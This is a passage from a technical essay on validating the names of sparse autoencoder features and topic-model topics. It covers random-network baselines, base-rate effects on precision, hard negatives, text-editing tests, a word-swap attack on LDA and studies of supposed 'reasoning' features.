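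They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a version of Llama 3.1 describe each one. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used each description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks.

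Random networks can score well because they still pass on information about their input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of two directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two words. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

Only the directions have changed, not the strengths, so an SAE can still learn to separate the two words. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the structure can remain after these steps too, but they leave open how much this explains their main result.

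The features found in random networks were mostly simple. One was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches, running shoes or medical training devices. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and in Tony Stark, the film character. The description generated with Llama for the second feature was nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In this case, the list of top tokens was a better guide than the written description.

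To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but generally stayed lower in random ones. Some features of the trained network were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well, whereas features with a wider spread in the random networks generally had worse descriptions. An average over all features hides this difference, because a feature that is active on one word is easy to describe in either kind of network.

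### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but kept parts of the SAE random. In its interpretability test, GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE. For each feature, it then judged 50 passages that activated it and 50 random passages that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives results for one common type of SAE on Gemma-2 2B.

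| Random part of the SAE | What training could change | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 0.90 on average |
| Decoder directions, which had to stay close to their random starting points | The encoder, and the directions within that limit | 0.88 on average |
| Encoder weights | The activation thresholds and the decoder | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, but the table supports this only for the second row. In that version the encoder was trained, and because the encoder determines when each feature is active, a score that tests predictions of activation might well stay high. When the encoder was random, most features scored 0.7 or below. This second comparison is more relevant to what features detect, and in it training made a large difference.

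The decoder directions were also only partly random. Training could change them, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this minimum and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training moves it towards. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. But this freedom doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, the single feature that best identified a concept, such as positive sentiment, was almost as accurate (0.64, compared with 0.66).

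They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When all the directions were equally common, the type of SAE in the table accounted for about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three directions. As with Tom Swift's boxes, it accounted for most of the variation without finding most of what had produced it. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%.

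### What high scores can still show

The two studies show that we can't conclude from a high average score that an SAE has found concepts the network learned, but they do not show that the names are wrong. A feature that is active on "trainers" in a random network does detect that word, so "the word 'trainers'" would be an accurate name for it.

Neither group rejects SAEs. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs on trained networks capture more than those on random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In their tests, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, and at identifying a concept from a single feature in 21 of 30.

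Researchers who work on SAEs have mostly accepted the results but disputed what they mean. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the findings on random networks were valid but were partly due to how the descriptions were written and scored. Later work supports this concern. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of interpretability score on two language models and found that most of the variation in scores came from choices about the procedure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the others are noisier than people assume.

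These replies explain how a useful feature and a trivial one can get the same score, but they don't make the score any better at distinguishing them. The commenter on LessWrong was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. That may not matter to someone sorting documents, but it matters much more to someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour. If a feature named "bribery" is active only on the word "bribery", finding it active shows that the word is in the text, which a text search would also show.

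## Testing a name by predicting activation on unseen text

Suppose we can't decide whether to name a feature "bribery" or "the word 'bribery'". If it detects bribery, it should be active in a passage about an official who accepts an envelope of cash, even if the word never appears. If it detects only the word, it should be inactive there but active in a spelling list that includes "bribery". We can collect passages like these, use each name to predict the feature's activation, and then measure the activation to see which name predicted it better. The same test works for a topic if we use the topic's share of the document in place of activation.

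### The procedure

The first step is to choose the name using one set of texts and then keep it fixed. If the namer can revise the name after seeing the test passages, a good score shows only that the name fits passages it was written to fit. The test passages should come from documents that were not used to choose the name, because two passages from one article often share people, places and phrases.

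The test set should include passages that activate the component, from weakly to strongly, and a random sample of passages that don't. It should also include hard negatives, which are passages that don't activate the component but describe something similar to the named concept or share its words. For the name "bribery", a hard negative might be an article about a lawful political donation. A person or language model then reads the name and each passage, without seeing the activations, and predicts whether the component is active.

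The range of activations tested matters because strong activations are usually the easiest to predict. The hypothetical feature described earlier was most active on 1,000 legal words and less active on 19,000 dates. The name "law" would correctly predict all of its strongest activations but only 5% of the tokens on which it is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a milder version of this in real features. Its tests were easier on examples from the top tenth of a feature's activations than on examples with weaker activations.

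Weak activations may matter less than strong ones for some purposes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, used Claude 3 Opus to grade about 1,000 activating passages per feature by how well they matched the feature's interpretation. Strong activations matched closely, while weaker ones often involved related ideas or generalisations. The paper points out that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is a fair reason to discount weak activations for someone who wants to steer the model, but less so for someone who treats any activation as a sign that the concept is present. Reporting results separately for weak and strong activations would serve both.

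A score also needs a baseline, since 80% accuracy could be good for a subtle feature but poor for one that follows a single word. One baseline is a rival name, such as "crime" for the bribery feature. Another is a program that predicts activation whenever a passage contains one of the component's top words. If the name does no better than this program, it adds nothing useful to the word list. A third is a name taken at random from another component, which shows how well the judge does without relevant information.

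### Base rates

Three numbers describe the judge's predictions. Recall is the proportion of active passages that the judge predicts to be active. The false positive rate is the proportion of inactive passages that the judge wrongly predicts to be active. Precision is the proportion of predicted activations that are correct, and it depends on how common active passages are:

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)]

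where p is the proportion of passages in which the component is active.

Suppose a component is active in 1% of passages, and predictions based on its name have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The table compares a balanced test, which has equal numbers of active and inactive passages, to a sample of ordinary text.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 100 | 100 |
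| Inactive passages | 100 | 9,900 |
| Correct predictions of activation | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 5 | 495 |
| Precision | 80 / 85 = 94% | 80 / 575 = 14% |

Both columns use the same name, component and judge. But if someone searched ordinary text for passages that fit the name, the component would be inactive in about six out of seven of them.

With the same recall, 80% precision in ordinary text would require a false positive rate of about 0.2%. A small test can't measure a rate that low. If a judge makes no mistakes on 50 random inactive passages, the true false positive rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean a precision of about 12%.

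Hard negatives help because false positives are likely to be concentrated among them. Suppose 2% of inactive passages are hard negatives, and the judge is wrong on 60% of these and 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then about 2.2%, with more than half of the errors coming from hard negatives. A random sample of 50 inactive passages would contain only one hard negative on average. It is more efficient to sample the two groups separately and weight each group's error rate by how common the group is. In this case precision comes to 27%.

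### Whether people can match labels to documents

Political scientists often use a topic's share of a document as a measurement, for example of how much attention a senator pays to health care. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, reviewed 20 articles mentioning topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. More than half gave only word lists as evidence of what their topics meant. Only five reported a check designed for their own case, such as comparing a topic with outside events. The researchers in these studies may well have read many of the documents too, but readers can't assess checks that an article doesn't report.

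Ying and colleagues had a topic whose top ten words, beginning "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage", would suit the label "healthcare". But after reading the documents, they labelled it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". A finding that female legislators talk more about reproductive rights would mean something quite different from a finding that they talk more about health care.

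The topic came from a 100-topic model of 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. The researchers compared two sets of labels for 20 of the topics. They wrote one set after studying each topic's top words and 50 representative posts. Research assistants wrote the other using only each topic's most probable words and its top words by FREX ranking.

| Label from words and posts | Label from words alone |
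|---|---|
| Equal Pay for Women | Working Class |
| Student Loan/Debt | Economy |
| Drug Abuse | Prescription Medicine |
| International Trade | Manufacturing |

Crowdworkers then read posts about domestic policy and did one of two tasks. In label intrusion, the worker finds the one label out of four that doesn't belong to the post, as in topic intrusion but with labels in place of word lists. In the optimal label task, the worker picks the best of four labels, and the correct answer is the label of the topic with the largest share of the post. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in either task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

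| Task | Wrong options | Labels from words and posts | Labels from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic | 70.3 | 49.0 |
| Label intrusion | International or military | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Optimal label | Domestic | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Optimal label | International or military | 96.4 | 91.8 |

When the intruder was a label such as "Terrorism", labels written from words alone did as well as those written after reading the posts. The difference became large only when the intruder was another domestic label. A test with easy wrong answers would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of reading the posts.

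Ying and colleagues acknowledge that even 70% may be too low for a study that depends on telling one domestic topic from another. They chose topics that they all found coherent and had labelled most consistently, so the other 80 would probably have done worse. Workers in the optimal label task also know that one of the four labels is right, so they never have to decide that a topic is absent. The task therefore can't measure how often a label would lead them to see the topic in text that doesn't contain it.

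### Applying a category to new documents

*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no expert labels and examines one topic at a time. An annotator reads a topic's 15 most probable words and seven of its documents, then names the category. The annotator next sees seven other documents, chosen so that the topic's share of each document is spread evenly over its range, with one share close to zero. The annotator rates how well each of these fits the category, from 1 to 5, then ranks them from most to least representative.

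The researchers compare the ratings with the topic's shares using Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of documents the two put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Seven documents make 21 pairs. If the annotator and the model agree on 16 and disagree on 5, τ is 11 / 21, or 0.52. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

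Hoyle and colleagues tested LDA, BERTopic and CTM, a neural topic model, on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. For each model and collection, annotators examined eight of the 50 topics. On Wikipedia, the annotators' ratings generally rose with the topic's share of the document, but the ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the model's scores. LDA did best and BERTopic worst. For several BERTopic topics, documents that annotators rated as fitting the category better tended to have lower scores.

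The annotators agreed much less about bills than about Wikipedia topics. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.31 and 0.37 for bills and between 0.55 and 0.71 for Wikipedia topics. It was 0.80 for groups of articles built from Wikipedia's own categories, which suggests that the task itself is clear. There was no such comparison for bills, so some of the disagreement about them may be due to the difficulty of legislative text.

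When annotators disagreed, the topic was often too broad or combined several themes. When they agreed with one another but not with the model, the problem was usually how the model had assigned documents. BERTopic could leave relevant documents out of a topic because it puts each document in a single group. LDA sometimes assigned a whole document to a topic only because no other topic suited it better. In such cases, the topic's words and name might look fine even though its shares are misleading.

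A topic's NPMI rank gave almost no indication of whether its shares matched people's ratings (τ between −0.18 and 0.01).

The researchers also gave the task to language models. The larger ones could replace a single annotator on most measures. For ratings of individual documents, the estimated probability that GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator was 0.56 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on bills. For the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, it was 0.22 and 0.30. The models were less reliable at judging which topics were better, although individual people were not very reliable at this either. Replacing all the annotators with one language model would hide disagreement between people, which is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic.

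In this design, each annotator applies a category after reading seven examples of it, so the ratings may depend on details that the annotator remembers but didn't put in the name. To test the name itself, the researchers could give it to someone who had seen neither the examples nor the word list.

### Choosing the name before fitting the model

Researchers can also decide what a topic should be about before the model sees the documents. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (Eshima, Imai and Sasaki, 2020) lets researchers name some topics in advance and supply a few keywords for each, which prevents them from choosing a name afterwards because it suits their argument. The model can add other topics without keywords.

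Unlike an LDA topic, a keyword topic has two distributions over words: p₁ covers the whole vocabulary, and p₂ covers only the keywords. With probability π, the model draws the next word from the keywords, so overall

p(word | topic) = (1 − π) p₁(word) + π p₂(word)

Suppose a health topic has the keywords "hospital" and "medicare", π is 0.1, p₂ gives each keyword a probability of 0.5, and p₁ gives "hospital" a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of "hospital" is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. A word that isn't a keyword and has a probability of 0.02 in p₁ has an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The model estimates π from the data, so keywords that rarely occur with the topic's other words can have little influence.

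Eshima and colleagues compared their model's topics with human classifications of congressional bills and found that it classified documents better than LDA did. Its results also depended less on the random starting point than LDA's did.

The top-word list is weaker evidence for a topic's name when the researcher chose the topic's keywords in advance, because the model favours those words from the start. If "hospital" and "medicare" head the list for "Health", that may be partly because the researcher chose them. The rest of the topic could still be about something else, such as pension bills. A name chosen in advance therefore needs the same test on documents, and comparing the model's classifications with human ones is a good way to do it.

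### Predicting a feature's activation

Researchers have tested feature names this way since OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, which used a method called simulation. A language model reads an explanation of the neuron and predicts its activation at every token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations across all the tokens. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

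Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI later added two tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a passage and says whether anything in it fits the explanation. In fuzzing, the judge reads a passage with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit. Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection to test partly random SAEs, and Heap and colleagues used a form of fuzzing to compare trained and random networks.

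*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* separates two kinds of error. An explanation loses precision when a text refers to its concept but doesn't activate the neuron, and it loses recall when a text activates the neuron without referring to the concept. The paper found high error rates even among the highest-confidence explanations from OpenAI's study.

A good score can coexist with many errors partly because of how researchers choose the test passages. OpenAI tested each neuron on its highest-activating passages and a random selection. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five passages, where OpenAI's files list the strongest ones. For 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Knowing which passages are strong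 can therefore produce a better score than GPT-4's, even without knowing which tokens in them are active.

Chen found a more serious problem in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores. For 500 random GPT-2 features, 91% of the activating passages were 17 tokens long with the peak exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of activating passages that the judge accepts and the proportion of inactive passages that it rejects. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear.

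The language models showed no sign of exploiting this pattern. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. But passing the test is still poor evidence for a name if a rule can pass without using the name. Chen addresses this by cutting passages at random positions and comparing each score with the score for shuffled explanations. Under these conditions, a commercial model called Jev averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the explanations were informative.

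Balanced accuracy also hides the base-rate problem. The name in the earlier example has a balanced accuracy of (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5%, which looks excellent beside a precision of 14%. The same goes for a score that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use for frozen explanations:

score = 2 r⁺ r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

where r⁺ is the proportion of active passages that the judge matches to the explanation and r⁻ is the proportion of inactive passages that the judge rejects. An explanation vague enough to fit everything scores zero, which is an advantage. But the name in the example would score 0.87.

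Scores for individual features are also noisy. van der Ben and colleagues repeated their tests with different random selections of passages. The average over all features changed little, but the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one selection overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Scores may therefore be adequate for describing a whole SAE but too unreliable for judging a particular name. If a judge finds 40 of 50 active passages, the margin of error on the 80% recall is about 11 percentage points, so anyone who relies on one feature should test it on many more passages.

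### Scores with harder negatives

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a test close to the procedure described above. They took 100 random features from an SAE on each of eight language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma-2 9B. One language model named each feature from passages that included its strongest activations and some from each quarter of its activation range. A different language model then used the name to judge up to 50 active passages, again from across the range, and 50 random inactive ones, all from other articles.

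They then replaced the random inactive passages with hard negatives, which are passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. The table gives the average score over the eight models, with the range in brackets. The score is the probability that the judge rates an active passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Names written by | Random inactive passages | Hard negatives |
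|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.79 (0.72–0.83) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.76 (0.70–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |

With hard negatives, the names kept only about 60% to 70% of their advantage over guessing. Some differences between language models also disappeared. With Qwen's names, Llama-3.1 8B's features scored 0.82 against random passages and GPT-2's scored 0.75, but both scored about 0.68 against hard negatives. Much of the apparent advantage of the names for Llama's features came from distinguishing a feature's subject from unrelated text.

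Names too general for such distinctions seem to be common, even when people write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had named by hand and found only 235 different names. "Plural nouns" was the name of 101 features. Features in different layers of a model may detect the same thing, so a shared name is not necessarily a fault. But the researchers' notes on some of these features mention restrictions such as "algebra contexts" or a noun's position in the sentence. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, the plural nouns in a news report are hard negatives, and the name wrongly implies that the feature will be active on them.

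McCann proposes testing a name against the feature's closest neighbours. The judge would see one passage that activates the feature but not its neighbour, and another that does the opposite, and decide which fits the name better. If the name is "plural nouns" and both passages fit it equally well, the judge can only guess. An accurate name can therefore fail the test, because it may correctly describe what both features detect without distinguishing between them. McCann has not yet run this test, which would require roughly 32 times as many judgements as ordinary detection. It would be most useful when a researcher must choose which of several similar features to rely on.

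### Text that fits the name but leaves the feature inactive

When a passage fits a feature's name but doesn't activate the feature, the name may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. Random inactive passages seldom reveal either problem, because few of them fit the name. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes how earlier researchers generated new passages from the name or searched existing collections for matching ones.

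*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of what this can reveal. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature was about web development instructions, but texts generated from that explanation did not activate the feature at all. The feature was specific to Dart, a programming language. An explanation of another feature referred to third-person singular verbs, but the generated texts also failed to activate that feature, which was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both explanations are true of the passages that activate their features, so a test of recall would not have exposed the problem.

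Sometimes a name describes most of a feature's behaviour well, but the feature is inactive on some text that fits the name. An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at once, so an SAE with separate features for mathematics and algebra can use one fewer by leaving the mathematics feature inactive on algebra. This is called feature absorption. "Mathematics" would still be a reasonable name for that feature, but its inactivity would not show that a passage contained no mathematics. The Arabic script feature may be a case of absorption, since it was inactive on some occurrences of the prefix "al-" where a more specific feature was active.

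In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured another kind of gap by paraphrasing passages that activated a feature and checking whether the feature stayed active. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each point and set the rest to zero. The table shows how often features of a GPT-2 layer stayed active in a small SAE and in a larger one that also had a higher k.

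| Features | 3,072-feature SAE | 12,288-feature SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active at least 50% of the time | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Active 0.5% to 5% of the time | 65.0% | 58.5% |

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues varied the SAE's size and k separately. Size made little difference. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, although it made the SAE better at reconstructing the model's activations. Rare features were often barely above the top-k cut-off, so a slight change in wording could let another feature replace them. The active features closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

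These failures don't all count against a feature's name. If a feature detects the word "trainers", it should become inactive when a paraphrase says "running shoes". The results are a problem for names that describe a meaning. Even if the name of a rare feature in the larger SAE perfectly captured the meaning shared by a passage and its paraphrases, a judge using that name would wrongly predict the feature's activation on roughly 40% of the paraphrases.

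Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Such passages often contain "wait", but so does a request to wait by the entrance. After the researchers removed cue words like this, features from two ordinary types of SAE, which process one token at a time, found fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages. Features from an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text found 66%. The name "backtracking" for one of the ordinary features might still score well on normal text, because the cue words and the reasoning usually occur together there.

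## Testing a name by editing the text

We can edit a passage to change a cue word such as "wait" but keep the reasoning around it, or to change the reasoning but keep the cue word. We then run the edited text through the model and measure how much the feature's activation changes.

### Three edits

One test is to insert the component's top words into a passage where the named concept is absent. If the activation rises, the words are enough to activate the component. A second test is to remove or replace those words in a passage where the concept is present. If the activation falls, the component depends on the words. A third is to paraphrase such a passage, keeping its meaning but changing as much of the wording as possible. If the activation persists, the component probably responds to the meaning.

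The table shows what each edit should do to a feature that might detect either bribery or the word "bribery".

| Edit | Example | If it detects bribery | If it detects the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the top words | Add "bribery" to a spelling list | Stays inactive | Becomes active |
| Remove or replace them | Change "bribery" to "the offence" in a news report | Stays active | Becomes inactive |
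| Paraphrase | Retell the report in other words, without "bribery" | Stays active | Becomes inactive |

After replacing one word, the news report may still contain "corrupt", "payment" and "minister", and the feature could depend on any of them. A good paraphrase changes those words too, along with the word order and style.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the right result of a test depends on the name being tested. They rank tests with counterexamples and hard negatives as stronger evidence for a feature's description than ordinary prediction on unseen text.

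Edits also need controls. Inserting three words into the middle of a sentence makes the passage strange, and the strangeness alone might change the activation. Inserting three unrelated words instead would show how much of the change comes from the strangeness. If the edit is a paraphrase, someone has to check that the new text still contains the concept.

### Editing a document in LDA

For an LDA topic, we can work out the effect of an insertion in advance. One common algorithm assigns each word in a document to a topic, then estimates topic k's share as

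θ_k = (N_k + α) / (N + Kα)

where N_k is the number of words assigned to the topic, N is the number of words in the document, K is the number of topics, and α is the prior, a small constant that keeps every share above zero.

Suppose there are 50 topics, α is 0.1, and the model assigns 5 of a document's 100 words to the law topic. The topic's share is (5 + 0.1) / (100 + 5), or 4.9%. If we insert ten of the topic's top words and the model assigns them all to the topic, the share rises to (15 + 0.1) / (110 + 5), or 13.1%. If the model assigns only five of the ten to the topic, the share still rises to 8.8%.

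Adding a topic's top words raises the topic's share even in an unrelated document, such as a recipe, because LDA uses only word counts. Removing those words lowers the share for the same reason. Both results follow almost automatically from how the model works, so they are hardly evidence for the topic's name.

Inserting words into a text can still give evidence against a topic's name if some of the top words don't fit the name. The Associated Press topic called "Education" also gives high probability to "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy". Adding these words to a report of a shipwreck would probably raise the topic's share of the report, even though the report has nothing to do with schools.

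A paraphrase is more informative because LDA has no information about which words mean the same thing. Suppose the model assigns 15 of a document's 100 words to the law topic, which gives a share of 14.4%, and we then paraphrase the document at the same length. If the topic also covers the new words, such as "attorney" in place of "lawyer", the share stays about the same. If the model assigns only three of the new words to the topic, the share falls to 3.0%. The paraphrase tests how much legal vocabulary the topic covers, which a list of ten words can't show.

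Tools such as BERTopic group whole documents by similarity of meaning, so inserting a topic's top words may have no effect. All three edits are informative for these topics.

### Attacks on LDA

The best measurements of how small wording changes affect LDA come from security research. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *EvaLDA*, designed an attack that changes a few words in a document to raise or lower a chosen topic's share. They give the example of a conference that uses LDA to match papers with reviewers, where an author could reword a paper to get a friendly reviewer.

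For each word in the document, the candidate replacements are its dictionary synonyms and the words close to it in an embedding. The attack estimates how much each swap would raise the target topic's share and makes the best swaps, up to a limit. The estimate depends only on how probable the document's words are in the target topic, so the attack in effect searches for the permitted replacements that rank highest on the topic's usual top-word list.

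Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 machine-learning papers and 50 Associated Press articles. The table shows the average rise in the target topic's rank within a document and in its share.

| | Papers | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,211 | 192 |
| Proportion of words replaced | 1% | 2% |
| Original rank of the target topic | 10th | 6th |
| Rise with synonyms and other close words | 2.6 places, 1.7 points | 0.9 places, 2.3 points |
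| Rise with synonyms only | 0.5 places, 0.3 points | 0.4 places, 1.2 points |

Replacing words with synonyms comes closest to paraphrasing, and it had little effect. Replacing them with other close words often changes the meaning. In a 111-word report of a criminal trial, the attack replaced "testimony" with "conviction" and "judge" with "prosecutor". One topic then rose from 10th place to 4th, and its share increased from 2.0% to 13.3%.

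The two new words can't explain most of that rise. With 75 topics and a prior of 0.1, each word assigned to a topic in a document of this length adds 1 / (111 + 7.5), or about 0.8 percentage points, to the topic's share. The rest must have come from about 11 unchanged words that the model reassigned to the topic. Zhou and colleagues show that "charges" and "trial" were much more prominent after the attack. Changing a few words can shift the topic mixture, which then changes how the model assigns the other words. Some of the rise may also be due to chance, since the algorithm is partly random and this is a single document.

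The attack uses full knowledge of the model to find the most damaging words, so ordinary rewording of the same number of words should affect a topic's share less. But a real paraphrase changes far more than 1% or 2% of a document, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would affect the share.

### "Reasoning" features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied similar edits to SAE features. In several earlier studies, researchers had looked for features that detect reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on other text. They named the features after this contrast, not after their top words. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore".

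Ma and colleagues use a simple model to show why an SAE might favour such words. They write the activations on a reasoning passage as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue word, a is its strength, and b g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and is spread over many other directions. The SAE's penalty on total strength, with weight λ, reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

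Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. Each of the other directions has a typical strength of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.3 about 0.3% of the time, and nearly all of them disappear. The cue survives because it is concentrated in one direction, even though the other activity is just as large in total.

This argument assumes that reasoning passages have nothing in common except the cue. If reasoning had a constant direction of its own, the SAE would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, which are the main evidence.

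They studied six language models and two collections of worked reasoning. One has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and the other has 6,000 questions on a wide range of subjects. General web text served as the comparison. They cut everything to passages of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, and calculated an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning − average on web text) / pooled standard deviation

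They then took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning collection or method of ranking features.

The candidate features depended heavily on the choice of collection. Ma and colleagues compared the two lists of 100 in six Gemma-3 layers and found only 11 to 32 features on both. If the features detected reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped much more.

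### Inserting tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning collection. They then inserted top tokens into 500 passages of web text, using eight strategies. Some strategies put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. Others inserted pairs or triples of tokens that often occur together, or added the context that usually comes before a token.

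They calculated d again, this time between the edited and unedited passages, and classified each feature by the strongest of its eight results. The table gives the percentage of features in each band, separately for the 14 main configurations and the four that used older Gemma-2 models.

| Effect of inserting tokens | Main configurations: range | Main configurations: average | Gemma-2: range |
|---|---|---|---|
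| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 23–66% | 44% | 1–8% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% | 12% | 4–18% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% | 18% | 29–36% |
| Negligible (below 0.2, or not significant) | 10–55% | 26% | 44–57% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features in the main configurations responded to the inserted tokens. A few extra tokens add no reasoning to a web page, so features that detect reasoning should have stayed inactive. Most of them became active instead, as we would expect from their top tokens. In this case, a list of top tokens would have been a more accurate label than "reasoning", the name researchers had given the features.

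The 90% figure includes small effects, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random edited passage had a higher activation than a random unedited one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. For a d of 0.8, it would be 71%. Real activations are much more uneven, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The 45% to 90% range also leaves out the other eight configurations, where the proportion that responded ran from 43% in Gemma-2 to 96% in a Gemma-3 model with a different ranking method.

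Taking the strongest of eight results makes the effects look larger, but it probably didn't create many false responses. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature with no real response would rarely reach 0.2 on any of the eight strategies. Under this rule, a feature counts as responding even if the other seven strategies had no effect.

Ma and colleagues also report mean activations for one layer of Gemma-3 12B. These were 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, and they describe the last two as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians for web text and reasoning. A few very strong activations probably dominate the means.

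A more serious problem is that the experiment has no control with unrelated tokens. Putting tokens at the start of the passage was the best strategy for 70% of the features in that layer, but web pages rarely begin with three disconnected tokens, and some features might react to any such disruption. If so, the result would still count against the name "reasoning", but it would not support a name based on the tokens.

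Insertion also can't show that a feature needs its top tokens. A feature that was active both on "wait" and on reasoning without that word would respond strongly when "wait" was inserted. To identify such features, the researchers would have to remove the top tokens from reasoning passages and check whether the feature stayed active. They did not do this for the features that responded to insertion, and they acknowledge that some features may combine a verbal cue with an aspect of reasoning.

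### Counterexamples written by a language model

In the main configurations, 364 of the 1,400 candidate features did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these with the language model Gemini 3 Pro. Given each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, the model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating passages meant to keep the reasoning.

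A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after finding three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as detecting reasoning or not.

None of the 248 features passed. The other eight configurations produced 126 more tests, and no feature passed those either.

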